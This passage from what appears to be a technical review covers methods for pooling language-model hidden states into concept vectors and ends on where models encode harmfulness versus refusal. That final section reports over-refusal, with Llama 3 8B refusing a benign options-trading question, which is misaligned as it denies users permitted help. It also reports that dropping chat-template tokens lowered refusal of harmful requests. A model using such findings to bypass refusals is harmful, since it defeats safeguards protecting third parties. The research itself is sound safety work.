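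|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings, GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Two meanings, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Two meanings, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Same words reordered, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The last row controls for word order and grammatical role, using pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, reordering the words produced a distance about 40 per cent as large as the distance between two meanings. A distance of 0.2 between two mentions of a concept could therefore come from sentence structure alone.

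In all three models, the distance between meanings was greatest in the middle layers and then fell, while the model's predictions for the next token diverged most in the late layers. Scott and colleagues infer that the late layers still contain the distinction, but in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture well. They didn't subtract a baseline, so changes in the shared offset could explain some of the fall. Ethayarajh found that even random words had a similarity of almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer. Scott and colleagues reply that, in other work on decoder-only models, the offset was strongest in the middle layers, which would make their middle-layer distances too small.

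A more serious problem is that some of their sentence pairs can't test what a decoder-only model does with a word's meaning. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so the distance between the two states at "pen" has to be zero. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the state at "bank" can't reflect the river.

The same problem affects their second experiment, which swapped states between sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping the states at "bank" would change nothing, so such pairs can't explain the large reported effects unless the states were swapped at a later token. Their table is better evidence of how much earlier wording changes a word's state than of how well the model separates meanings.

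### When the context gives words new relationships

Most sentences change a word's state without changing how concepts relate. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed that a long enough context can change those relationships. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a square grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of words produced by moving from each word to a neighbouring one. The model had to predict a valid next word, although nothing in the text described the grid.

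Each word's vector was the average of its hidden states over its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. As the sequence grew longer, the vectors in a late layer came to form a grid like the one used to generate the sequence. In a similar test with the words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, but at layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were in the ring. A researcher comparing the two words' vectors would therefore reach different conclusions at the two layers, even with the same text.

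To measure how well the vectors fit the layout, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

Suppose "apple" is next to "bird", "bird" is next to "sand", and each word's vector is a single number. If the values are 0, 3 and 1, then E, the sum of the squared differences between neighbors, is 9 + 4 = 13. If the values change to 0, 1 and 2, E falls to 1 + 1 = 2. In Park and colleagues' experiments, E reached its lowest value shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. E would also be low if all the vectors were the same, but the vectors for different words remained distinct.

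Strong existing relationships were harder to override. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order on a ring, the two directions of greatest variation still showed the usual order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order with enough context, so the main pattern in a set of concept vectors doesn't always reflect the relationships the model is using.

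*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B and found the same general effect. But for some combinations of model and layout, the new structure formed early and then weakened as the context grew.

These sequences are unlike ordinary prose, so the effect in a normal conversation is probably smaller. The results still matter for averages over several mentions in one long document. The first mention of "phishing" may have a few words before it and the twentieth several thousand, and a plain average gives them equal weight. Park and colleagues partly avoided mixing early and late mentions by averaging only over a recent window. A researcher can also average the early and late mentions separately and compare the two.

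### One average for several meanings

If a word has several meanings, averaging over its mentions produces a weighted mix:

v = Σ p_s m_s

Here m_s is the average state for meaning s, and p_s is the share of mentions with that meaning. Suppose that nine in ten mentions of "bomb" in a collection of texts refer to a weapon and one in ten to a bath product. If the average states are (10, 0) for the weapon and (0, 10) for the bath product, then

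v = 0.9 × (10, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 10) = (9, 1)

The average depends on how often each meaning of a word appears in the texts. Suppose a model's hidden state for "bomb" is (10, 0) when the word means the weapon and (0, 10) when it means the bath product. If 90% of the mentions in a collection mean the weapon, the average is (9, 1), which is not the state of any single mention. Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the weapon and 0.11 with the bath product, so it would work for detecting the weapon but not the bath product. In a collection of cosmetics reviews with the opposite mix, the average would be (1, 9). The two vectors for "bomb" would have a similarity of only 0.22, although the model and the method are the same. With an equal mix, the average would be (5, 5), which has a similarity of 0.71 with each meaning and doesn't represent either of them well.

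The mix of meanings also varies by chance. Schiekiera and colleagues used 50 sentences for each noun. In a random sample of that size, about five would refer to the bath product, with a standard deviation of about two. This variation barely changes the direction of the average here, but it would matter more if the rarer meaning had much longer hidden-state vectors.

One solution is to group the mentions by the similarity of their states and average each group separately. In the example, this gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) instead of (9, 1). It works best if the meanings are far apart compared with the variation within each meaning, and if each has enough mentions. With 45 mentions of the weapon and 5 of the bath product, random noise in the bath product's average has three times the standard deviation of noise in the weapon's.

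Clustering methods can also find groups that have nothing to do with meaning. A common method, k-means, divides the states into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the word has only one meaning. The groups might reflect topic, grammar or position, all of which affect the states. Reading some sentences from each group is a simple check. If the researcher knows which meaning the word has in each sentence, averaging the states separately for each meaning is safer than clustering.

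In a decoder-only model, clustering can separate a word's meanings only if the text before the word provides a clue. "She dropped the bomb into the bath" and "She dropped the bomb onto the city" have identical states at "bomb", so the two mentions always fall in the same group. A later mention in the same passage may work better, because by then the model has processed "bath" or "city".

Clustering is less likely to help with "phishing" in harmful and benign requests, because the word usually means the same thing in both. The requests differ in purpose, and if the purpose is stated after the name, the name's hidden states contain nothing to cluster by.

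### Reading a second copy of the text

Researchers can let the hidden states over a name reflect later text, without changing the model, by including the whole text twice. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with an instruction such as "Rewrite the sentence", followed by two copies of the sentence, both supplied by the researcher. The average covers only the second copy, so every state in it can include information from the complete first copy.

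For the earlier example, the prompt would be "Rewrite the request: Explain phishing so that I can rob my neighbour. Rewritten request: Explain phishing so that I can rob my neighbour". The state at the second "phishing" can depend on "rob my neighbour" in the first copy, so it no longer has to match the corresponding state for the request about training staff.

Springer and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with sets of three sentences that shared the same first half: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with a different meaning. When each sentence appeared once in the input, the states of the first half were identical across all three. When each sentence appeared twice, the researchers averaged the states over only the first half of the second copy. The original's average was usually closer to the paraphrase's than to that of the sentence with a different meaning, so information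 from the second half had reached the earlier words.

They also tested averages over whole texts on a subset of a standard benchmark, which covers tasks such as search, classification and judging sentence similarity. Repetition raised Mistral 7B's average score from 45.88 to 55.07 without further training. The gain was largest for sentence similarity, where the score rose from 56.97 to 72.40. Repetition also raised the average scores of Llama 2 7B and 13B, but Llama 2 7B did worse on two of the six types of task, including search, where its score fell from 18.63 to 16.12.

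Repetition helped much less after Springer and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to produce vectors for these tasks. With vectors read from the last token, the model scored 64.68 with repetition and 63.98 without. A version trained with each token able to attend to later text scored 64.23. Access to later text therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit of repetition, and Springer and colleagues don't explain the rest.

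Repeating the text might also help when a name is split into several tokens. In the second copy, the state at "ph" can include information from the complete word in the first, so the states being averaged may have more in common. Springer and colleagues didn't test repetition on names.

Repetition also adds context. The second "phishing" follows an instruction to rewrite and an earlier use of the same word, so its state may partly reflect copying. At the second "Explain", the model can predict "phishing" with near certainty, which it can rarely do in ordinary text. Springer and colleagues found that small changes to the instruction, such as "repeat" instead of "rewrite", worked equally well for whole texts. The baseline words should still go through the same repeated prompt. Processing the text twice roughly doubles the computation, and the code has to select the name's second occurrence,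 not the first.

Any change in the later text can affect the states, so a difference between the second copies doesn't show that the model has represented the purpose as harmful. One control is to vary a detail that has no bearing on harm, such as changing "train my staff on Tuesday" to "train my staff on Thursday". If this changes the average at "phishing" about as much as replacing "train my staff" with "rob my neighbour" does, the effect of that replacement is weak evidence about harm.

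Another option is to let the model continue the text and average over the tokens it generates, which can all draw on the full request. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3 14B image captions and asked it to imagine the scenes. They then measured whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that were similar according to a separate vision model. The alignment score was 0.410 for averages over 128 generated tokens and 0.184 for averages over the prompt. Averaging over the prompt was no better than using the best single token near its end. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because early tokens can't draw on later ones.

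An average over generated tokens represents the model's whole response rather than the concept's name. If the model explains phishing to a staff trainer but refuses to help a would-be robber, the two averages will differ largely because one covers an explanation and the other a refusal.

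## How do averaging and its alternatives compare in tests?

No pooling rule does best in every test. In the largest comparison, averaging over a whole passage did only slightly better than using the last token's hidden state. Averaging has a clearer advantage on text that the model generates itself. Few tests use short names. One test with similar inputs got excellent results from hidden states after the name, but it probably didn't compare them with an average over the name's own tokens.

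### Nineteen rules on the same passages

*PoolBench* keeps the data and the scoring the same and changes only the pooling rule. Agarwal applied 19 rules to 37,693 passages in three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each of 17 concepts, a linear probe had to separate passages with the concept from passages without it, using one pooled vector per passage. She trained the probe on four fifths of the training passages, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until she had a score for every passage. She also ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 19 for each combination of concept and model. These are some of the results, averaged over the three models:

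| Pooling rule | AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level mean (average four chunks, then average the results) | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Mean, using only the ten most informative attention heads | 0.7727 | 6.76 |
| Mean weighted by attention | 0.7702 | 7.82 |
| Plain mean | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Mean of states scaled to length 1 | 0.7692 | 7.97 |
| Mean over the last piece of each word | 0.7688 | 7.06 |
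| Last token | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Maximum in each coordinate | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
| Mean weighted by word rarity | 0.6057 | 16.45 |
| First token | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

In her power analysis, Agarwal treats differences of more than about 0.015 in the overall average as reliable. The two-level mean beats the last token by 0.0159, just above that threshold, and the plain mean beats it by 0.006, which is below the threshold.

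The last token's score is close to the plain mean's, but its average rank is much worse. The results for individual concepts in Llama help explain why:

| Concept | Last token | Plain mean | Two-level mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Conditionality ("if", "unless") | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.492 |
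| Hedging | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.441 |

The last token often scores slightly lower than the plain mean and occasionally scores much higher. Its average over all 17 concepts in Llama is higher (0.7768 against 0.7673), but without the concept of conditionality, the plain mean would lead by about 0.007.

Agarwal used Friedman's test to check whether the rules' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and found a p-value of 2.0 × 10⁻³⁶. In her follow-up test, two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 8.07 apart. By that threshold, the two-level mean is significantly ahead of the last token, with a lead of 8.42 ranks, but the plain mean, with a lead of 6.15, is not. She reports 77 significant pairs of rules, but applying this threshold to her published ranks gives only 15, so the figures seem to come from different calculations.

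### Problems with the scores

Hedging, causation, contrast and legal formality had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which is suspiciously low. If the pooled vectors contained no information about hedging, an AUROC from 700 passages of each kind would nearly always fall between 0.47 and 0.53. Agarwal nevertheless calls the low scores near chance and concludes that the models don't represent the concepts in a form that any pooling rule could recover.

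A flaw in the test seems more likely. Agarwal made the negative examples for these concepts by rewriting the positive passages without the telltale words, so each passage has a near-copy with the opposite label. If the copy is in the training data and the original is in the test data, the probe has learned the wrong label for a vector almost identical to the one it has to classify. A more flexible probe should memorise the copies better and therefore do worse. Consistent with this, a small neural network scored up to 0.18 lower than the linear probe on the hardest concepts. Keeping each pair in the same fifth of the data would test this explanation.

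Other concepts are too easy. The positive examples of academic tone are abstracts of scientific papers, and the negative ones are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic style, they are US bills and Yelp reviews. Most rules score close to 1 on both concepts in Llama, but the probe may have learned to recognise the source of the text rather than the concept.

Pooling could matter for six concepts between these extremes, including sentiment, frustration and conditionality. Agarwal reports that the two-level mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on each of them in every model, but her Llama results contradict this. In Llama, the two-level mean led by only 0.007 on frustration and trailed by 0.037 on sentiment and 0.200 on conditionality.

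The success of the two-level mean is also hard to explain, because its published formula gives almost the same result as the plain mean. The formula splits the passage into four consecutive chunks, averages each chunk, and then averages the four results. With 400 tokens, the chunks are equal in size and the result is exactly the plain mean. With 401 tokens, the chunks have 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, so each of the last 98 tokens counts about 2 per cent more than in the plain mean. Such a small change shouldn't raise the score on film reviews by 0.020, so the code probably doesn't follow the formula.

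At least two other formulas look wrong. Two rules are supposed to read the first token, whose hidden state is the same in every passage if all passages begin with the same start token. One scored 0.50, as it should, but the other scored 0.66. Another rule is supposed to read a single random token, yet it matches the plain mean to within 0.005 on nine concepts in Llama, which would be surprising unless the code averaged a large random sample of tokens. Agarwal herself reports that a rule meant to select tokens by their grammatical relations found no relations in any passage and fell back on the plain mean.

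Agarwal is the benchmark's only author, but she has released the passages, the hidden states and the code, so others can investigate these problems without running the models again. Until someone does, a difference of 0.01 between two kinds of average means little. Her results do suggest that most ways of averaging over a whole passage perform about equally well, and that the last token's hidden state works much better for some concepts than for others.

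### Did the choice of layer favour averaging?

Agarwal extracted hidden states from three layers of each model and used the layer where the plain mean scored highest. She chose the layer this way to avoid favouring the method that eventually scored best. But this could still favour averages in general, since a single token's hidden state might work best at another layer.

In reply, she compared the results across the three layers and found rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990 within each model. She calculated these over all combinations of concept and rule, however, and the concepts differ far more than the rules do. Suppose that 17 concepts have clearly different scores, and that two rules swap places on every one of them from one layer to the next. The correlation over the 34 scores would still be

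1 − (6 × 34) / (34 × (34² − 1)) ≈ 0.995

The check therefore shows that easy concepts stay easy at other layers, and reveals little about whether the same rules stay on top.

A second check avoided this problem by measuring agreement between layers for each concept separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the averages were 0.86 to 0.92, although agreement for contrast and causation fell as low as 0.34 in one model. Very poor rules, such as using the first token, can keep agreement high even if the order of the good rules changes between layers. Repeating the check with only the ten best rules would be more informative.

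### Pooling, construction and steering

Agarwal also compared methods for turning the pooled vectors into a concept's direction. Averaged over all concepts and pooling rules, difference in means scored 0.7373, the weights of a logistic probe 0.7313, and the first principal component of the differences 0.7057. A method from representation engineering, an earlier framework for steering, scored 0.5908. The best and worst methods differ by about 0.15, while the two-level mean and the last token differ by 0.016. She concludes that the method used to construct the direction matters more than the pooling rule.

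This comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares the best construction with the worst, but the best pooling rule with a reasonably good one. The best and worst pooling rules are 0.278 apart. The ordering is also unclear among methods that work reasonably well, since difference in means and the logistic probe are only 0.006 apart. Researchers should avoid the constructions that performed badly, but the results don't show that construction generally matters more than pooling.

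It is also unclear whether the main results use a logistic probe or a difference in means. Agarwal describes the AUROC of each pooling rule as that of a logistic probe, but those 19 scores average 0.7373, exactly her figure for difference in means.

The steering results were weak. Agarwal added each concept's direction to the model's hidden states and used a classifier to count the output tokens that expressed the concept. The score is the increase in that count divided by the length of the output, so a rise from 10 to 14 in a 200-token output scores 0.02. Most scores, averaged over the three models, were within 0.05 of zero. The pooling rules differed by 0.005 to 0.015, which she considers barely distinguishable from noise.

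Methods that detected a concept well didn't always steer the model well. In Llama, the plain mean separated bureaucratic passages from others perfectly, but steering with the resulting direction scored −0.095, so the output became less bureaucratic. The rule based on the ten best attention heads came second in detection, but its steering scores were near or below zero in Llama and Gemma.

Agarwal attributes the weak steering to the models' representations rather than to pooling. For Llama, the choice of layer could be a simpler explanation, because she used layer 31 of 32, which left few if any later layers to process the added vector. This can't explain the results for Gemma and Mistral, where she used layers further from the end. A direction that separates bills from restaurant reviews may also be a poor representation of what makes text bureaucratic.

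### From passages to names

Most of the passages have 300 to 500 tokens, whereas a name may have three, so results for passages may not carry over to names. For example, one rule in *PoolBench* averages only the last token of each word and scores 0.7688, almost the same as the plain mean's 0.7700. Most words in ordinary English prose are a single token, so the two averages cover nearly the same states. But if a one-word name has four tokens, leaving out the first three can change the vector substantially, because the state for the whole word usually forms at the last token.

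Reading only the last piece takes no more computation than averaging, but the result depends more on where the tokeniser splits the word.

Scaling the states to length 1 also made little difference in the benchmark. Very long states could still cause problems when comparing concept vectors, because cosine similarity gives a large influence to any coordinate that is large in every passage, while a trained probe can learn to ignore it.

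The kind of text affects which rule works better. Taking the maximum did worse than averaging in Agarwal's tests but better in two of the three tasks tested by Hazenoot and colleagues. Hazenoot's team pooled over sentences, where a few words can determine the topic. In a 400-token passage, a coordinate's largest value is more likely to come from an unrelated token.

On Goldberg and colleagues' text datasets, averaging clearly beat using the last token, but using the highest-scoring token worked even better. Those datasets mark the tokens that express each concept, so the evidence for a concept may be concentrated in fewer tokens than it is for a style such as academic tone. Researchers should therefore test a detection rule on texts of the same length and kind as those the detector will process.

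### Averaging text that the model generates

Wang and colleagues compared several pooling rules in the experiment described earlier, in which they prompted Qwen3 14B to imagine the scenes in image captions. For 1,024 captions from Wikipedia, they calculated the dot product of every pair of caption vectors. They did the same for the images, using vectors from a vision model, and measured how well the two tables of similarities agreed. Tables with the same pattern score 1, and unrelated tables score about 0.

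Averaging over 128 generated tokens scored 0.411, compared with 0.351 for taking the maximum in each coordinate, 0.293 for weighting tokens by attention, and 0.291 for the best single position. But averaging over tokens in the prompt did no better than using the best single tokens.

Generated text also did better in other tests. The next table shows how many of their ten nearest neighbours a caption and its image shared, and how well groups of captions matched groups of images (1 is a perfect match, and random grouping gives about 0).

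| Vector | Shared neighbours | Match between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of generated tokens | 12.1% | 0.095 |
| Mean of caption tokens | 7.8% | 0.040 |
| Last caption token | 6.2% | 0.045 |
| Last generated token | 2.9% | 0.006 |

For the caption, averaging is slightly better than the last token at finding neighbours and slightly worse at grouping. The last generated token does badly, perhaps because generation stops after 128 tokens even if the text is unfinished, as in one sample that ends with the word "Now".

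The comparison probably puts the prompt at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues used the final layer in their main tests but found that prompt vectors work best at intermediate layers. The gap between 0.411 and 0.184 for the prompt average may be smaller when each kind of text is read at its best layer.

### Does averaging add information or remove noise?

Wang and colleagues suspected that averaging might raise the score for reasons unrelated to meaning. To check, they added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and recalculated the score. The averaged vectors scored higher than the noisy ones when each caption was paired with its own image, but not after the researchers shuffled the images.

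A common version of this measure doesn't correct for having many coordinates and few samples. Adding noise increased its score, even with shuffled images, so the test used a corrected version. A researcher who repeats the test with the common version could mistake noise for agreement.

This control rules out one artefact, but the benefit could still come entirely from the ordinary effect of averaging, which partly cancels noise specific to single tokens. If so, adding noise back would make the match worse but make no difference with shuffled images, where there is nothing to match. The experiment showed this pattern.

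Wang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that different tokens carry different parts of the meaning. They averaged the first, middle and last thirds of the generated text separately and found that mixtures of the three averages beat any single one, but noise reduction could also explain that result. Their test on detailed image descriptions is more persuasive because its sources describe different things. They generated text from captions of three different regions of an image, and a mixture of the three vectors matched the whole image better than any single vector did.

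Averaging helps less if the generated text contains errors. When Qwen3 processed text written by another model, OLMo 3 7B, the score rose as the average included more tokens, then fell. For a caption about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin, OLMo placed the station in Ontario. Wang and colleagues suggest that the score fell because later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 had represented about the scene. An average over a model's explanation of a rare concept could include similar mistakes.

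Generating text is also slower, because a prompt needs one pass through the model and 128 new tokens need about 128 further steps. A concept vector made from the continuation would include the model's style and its usual opening phrases, such as "Okay, the user wants". A baseline made from continuations about other concepts could remove some of that.

### Learned weights and attention

A plain average gives every token the same weight. Attention pooling learns the weights instead:

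v = Σ a_t h_t, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

Training adjusts the vector q so that useful tokens get high values of q·h_t. If these values are 0, 0 and 2 for three tokens, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. With the hidden states from the first example, (7, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 10), the result is about (5.7, 8.7), which lies between the plain average (5, 6) and the last token's state (6, 10). The result would equal the plain average if all three values were the same, and it would approach the last token's state as the third value grew.

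This flexibility explains why learned weights were often among the best rules for merging word pieces in Ács and colleagues' tests. Learning the weights requires labelled examples, and in Llama 3.1 8B it adds 4,096 numbers to learn. With few examples, q can fit chance patterns in the training set. The vector also depends on the task. Weights learned for separating phishing from ordinary email may differ from those learned for separating phishing from ransomware, so a researcher can't assume that either result is a neutral representation of phishing.

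The model's own attention can supply weights without any labels. A simple rule gives each token a weight in proportion to the attention it receives. But in a decoder-only model, more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. If each of four tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08

out of a total of 4, and the last receives only 1/4. The first token therefore has 52 per cent of the weight and the last has 6 per cent. For a name in four pieces, this puts most weight on the piece that contains the least information about the whole word.

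Weighting tokens by the model's attention worked no better than weighting them equally. The difference was only 0.0002 in Agarwal's benchmark, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the attention-weighted average did much worse than the plain one on generated text.

Researchers can also use attention to select tokens, averaging only the few that receive the most. This has the same bias towards early tokens, and they must choose how many to keep. One remedy for the bias is to use the attention from a single later position, such as the last token of the request, because all earlier tokens then share the same total. Even then, a head may attend strongly to a token for information other than the concept in question.

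The second-best rule in the benchmark selects attention heads rather than tokens. Agarwal trained a probe on each head's output, kept the ten heads whose probes were most accurate for the concept, and averaged over all tokens. This rule uses labels that the plain average doesn't, yet it raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

### Keeping only part of the vector

Another approach keeps all the tokens but discards some directions in the pooled vector. Suppose the first of three coordinates reflects spelling and the other two meaning, and the averages for "phishing" and "pharming" are (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 16/25 = 0.64, entirely because of the spelling coordinate. Without it, the vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the similarity is 0.

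Real models don't store spelling in a single coordinate, so a researcher has to find a set of directions, or subspace, that captures meaning. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then

v′ = UUᵀv

is the part of v within it. A researcher might estimate such a concept subspace from groups of synonyms, and a token subspace from words that share their spelling but not their meaning. Both require suitable examples, and anything about the concept that lies outside the chosen directions is lost.

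Projecting each token's state and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then projecting, because both operations are linear. Projection can therefore remove unwanted information from an average, but it can't recover a peak or a combination of features that averaging removed.

The rule that weights words by rarity is an example of how projection can go wrong. A word that makes up a share p of all text gets a weight of 0.001 / (0.001 + p), so a word that makes up 5 per cent of text gets only about 0.02. The rule then removes the first principal component from the pooled vectors. It scored poorly, which Agarwal attributes to the low weight for common words.

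Her Llama results suggest that the projection is responsible instead. A rule that averages only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs also leaves out most very common words, yet it separated academic from other passages perfectly, while the rarity rule scored 0.515. If half the passages are scientific abstracts and half are Reddit posts, the direction of greatest variation may be the difference the probe needs. Researchers should therefore check what a direction represents before removing it.

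### Reading after a fixed sentence

The methods so far either average over the name's tokens or select among them. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, instead read hidden states after the name. Their prompt tells the model to remember a concept, names it, and continues with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They take the hidden states at selected tokens of that sentence, subtract a background vector for each position, and form a weighted average:

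v = Σ a_t (h_t − μ_t)

Here h_t is the state at token t of the fixed sentence, μ_t is the background at that position, and the weights a_t add up to 1. Gong and colleagues use the same weights for every concept and set them using other, single-token concepts.

Averaging over the tokens of a fixed sentence avoids several problems with averaging over a name. The sentence comes after the complete name, so each token's state can draw on all the name's pieces. The average includes the same number of states for short and long names, and two names that begin with the same piece don't automatically share a state in it.

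The method assumes that the model keeps information about the concept while it processes the sentence about Paris. Gong and colleagues describe the resulting vector as a concept part plus a residual. If the residual is shorter than the concept part, the distance between the vector and the true direction, with both scaled to length 1, is at most twice the ratio of the residual's length to the concept part's length. With a residual one tenth as long, the distance is at most 0.2, and the cosine similarity is at least 0.98. The bound is useful only if the residual is small, which they check on words whose directions they already know.

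Those directions come from J-lens, a method that estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the model's final-layer states at the same and later positions. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. J-lens then ranks tokens by how strongly a hidden state points in their directions.

In the split-word test, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each in two, such as "air" + "port". They computed a vector from the split word and checked whether the closest of the 500 J-lens directions was the original word's. The table shows the percentage of correct matches, for which random guessing would give 0.2%.

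| Model | After the fixed sentence | Mean of the two fragments | First fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.0 | 23.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.2 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.4 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 52.4 | 48.2 |

The gap is large, but the fragment mean is probably not an average of hidden states. Gong and colleagues object that averaging gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. This is true of fixed token vectors, such as J-lens directions, but not generally of hidden states from layers that have already combined the words. The fragment mean therefore most likely averages the fixed directions for "air" and "port". If so, the test shows that combining the fragments' separate meanings is a poor substitute for having the model process the whole word. It doesn't show that averaging the hidden states of a name's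 tokens at a middle layer works just as poorly.

Two features of the test also favour the fixed sentence. Its weights were chosen to agree with J-lens directions, although the 500 test words were not used to choose them. The test words are also assorted, and picking out "airport" from such a list is easier than distinguishing "phishing" from "pharming". A fairer comparison would use closely related names and include both the last piece's hidden state and the average over all the pieces.

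In another experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's output. They used sentences that require an unstated concept, such as one that describes a black hole and asks for its boundary (the event horizon). They removed that concept's vector from the model's hidden states and added the vector for a different concept. A swap counted as clean if the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's ten most likely continuations and the original answer dropped out. Across the five models, this happened in 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of trials, and in no more than 1.6 per cent with random directions. The vectors therefore contain information that the model uses, although many swaps fail.

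The method needs an existing J-lens or a similar tool for the model. With one available, setting the weights for Qwen3.6 27B took 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The choice of sentence may also matter. "French cities" is likely to interact with a sentence about Paris in a way that "phishing" doesn't, and subtracting the same background from every concept can't remove an effect specific to one. Repeating the measurement with a second, unrelated sentence would reveal such interactions.

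## At which tokens does a model represent that a request is harmful?

In the models tested so far, information about harm is easiest to distinguish from information about refusal at the last token of the user's instruction. The hidden states at the tokens of a word such as "bomb" mostly reflect the word itself. A vector that separates harmful from benign requests could reflect harm, an alarming word, the topic, or the model's tendency to refuse. These usually occur together, so researchers need cases where one occurs without the others.

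### Words, topics, harm and refusal

| Request | Alarming word | Topic is crime or violence | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" | Yes | No | No |
| "How can bank customers recognise phishing?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Write an email from a bank asking my neighbour for her password" | No | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for refusal because refusal depends on the model as well as the request. The first request is about a trading strategy called a strangle, but Llama 3 8B refused it in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Refusing a benign request like this one is called over-refusal. Models also make the opposite mistake and answer some harmful requests.

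If a researcher averages the hidden states for plainly harmful instructions and subtracts the average for everyday ones, the difference will contain some of all four properties. A probe trained on the same data can rely on any of them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that such probes mainly learn trigger words and typical phrasing. Its probe on Gemma 3 4B scored 99.0 per cent on harmful instructions from AdvBench, a common benchmark, but 24.4 per cent on cleaned versions of them.

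### Why the end of the instruction can contain more

A purpose stated after a concept's name can't affect the name's hidden states, because of causal attention. The last token of the instruction is the first one whose state can draw on the complete request. In "Explain phishing so that I can rob my neighbour", that token is at the end of "neighbour". The word has nothing to do with crime, but its hidden state can combine phishing with the plan to rob someone.

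A chat template then adds a few fixed tokens. In Llama 2 they mark the end of the instruction, and in Llama 3 and Qwen2 they also mark the start of the assistant's reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between two requests' hidden states at these positions must come from the earlier text. The model starts generating its reply from the last of these tokens, so that token is a natural place to look for a coming refusal.

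The last token of the name can also be the last token of the instruction, as in "I want to rob my neighbour, so explain phishing". If the name has three tokens, the hidden state at the end of the instruction makes up a third of the average. If a full stop followed "phishing", the instruction would end on the full stop, and the average would leave out the hidden state there.

### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

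Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first found that the models refused fewer harmful instructions when the template's closing tokens were missing. The refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 58.9 in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81.3 in Qwen2. This suggests that the models partly form a refusal while processing those tokens, although the unfamiliar format could also have caused the drop.

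Their main test used requests for which harm and refusal disagree. They averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2 and the request is on the refused-harmful side. The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so we can tell which of these the side represents only by testing harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless requests that it refuses.

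At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted were on average closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers. Many of the refused harmless requests contained words such as "kill" or "strangle", so alarming words alone don't explain the grouping at the end of the instruction.

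The choice of requests weakens this evidence, because the accepted harmful requests probably differ in topic and phrasing between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues selected them separately for each position. For the end of the instruction, they could use requests that the model accepted only without the template's closing tokens. For the end of the template, they added a third benchmark, Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the other two, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Running the same requests through both tests would remove this problem.

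The averages also hide many exceptions. Zhao and colleagues used the score at the end of the instruction to classify requests as harmful or harmless. It correctly classified 78.5 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that the models refused, depending on the model. For the harmful requests that the models accepted, it was correct for 93.9 per cent in Llama 2, but only 59.3 per cent in Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent in Qwen2.

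They also tested the tokens around these two positions, starting two tokens before the end of the instruction. Only the end of the instruction grouped both kinds of mismatched request by harm in all three models. An alarming word in the middle of a longer request was outside this range, so the experiment didn't compare its tokens with the end of the instruction.

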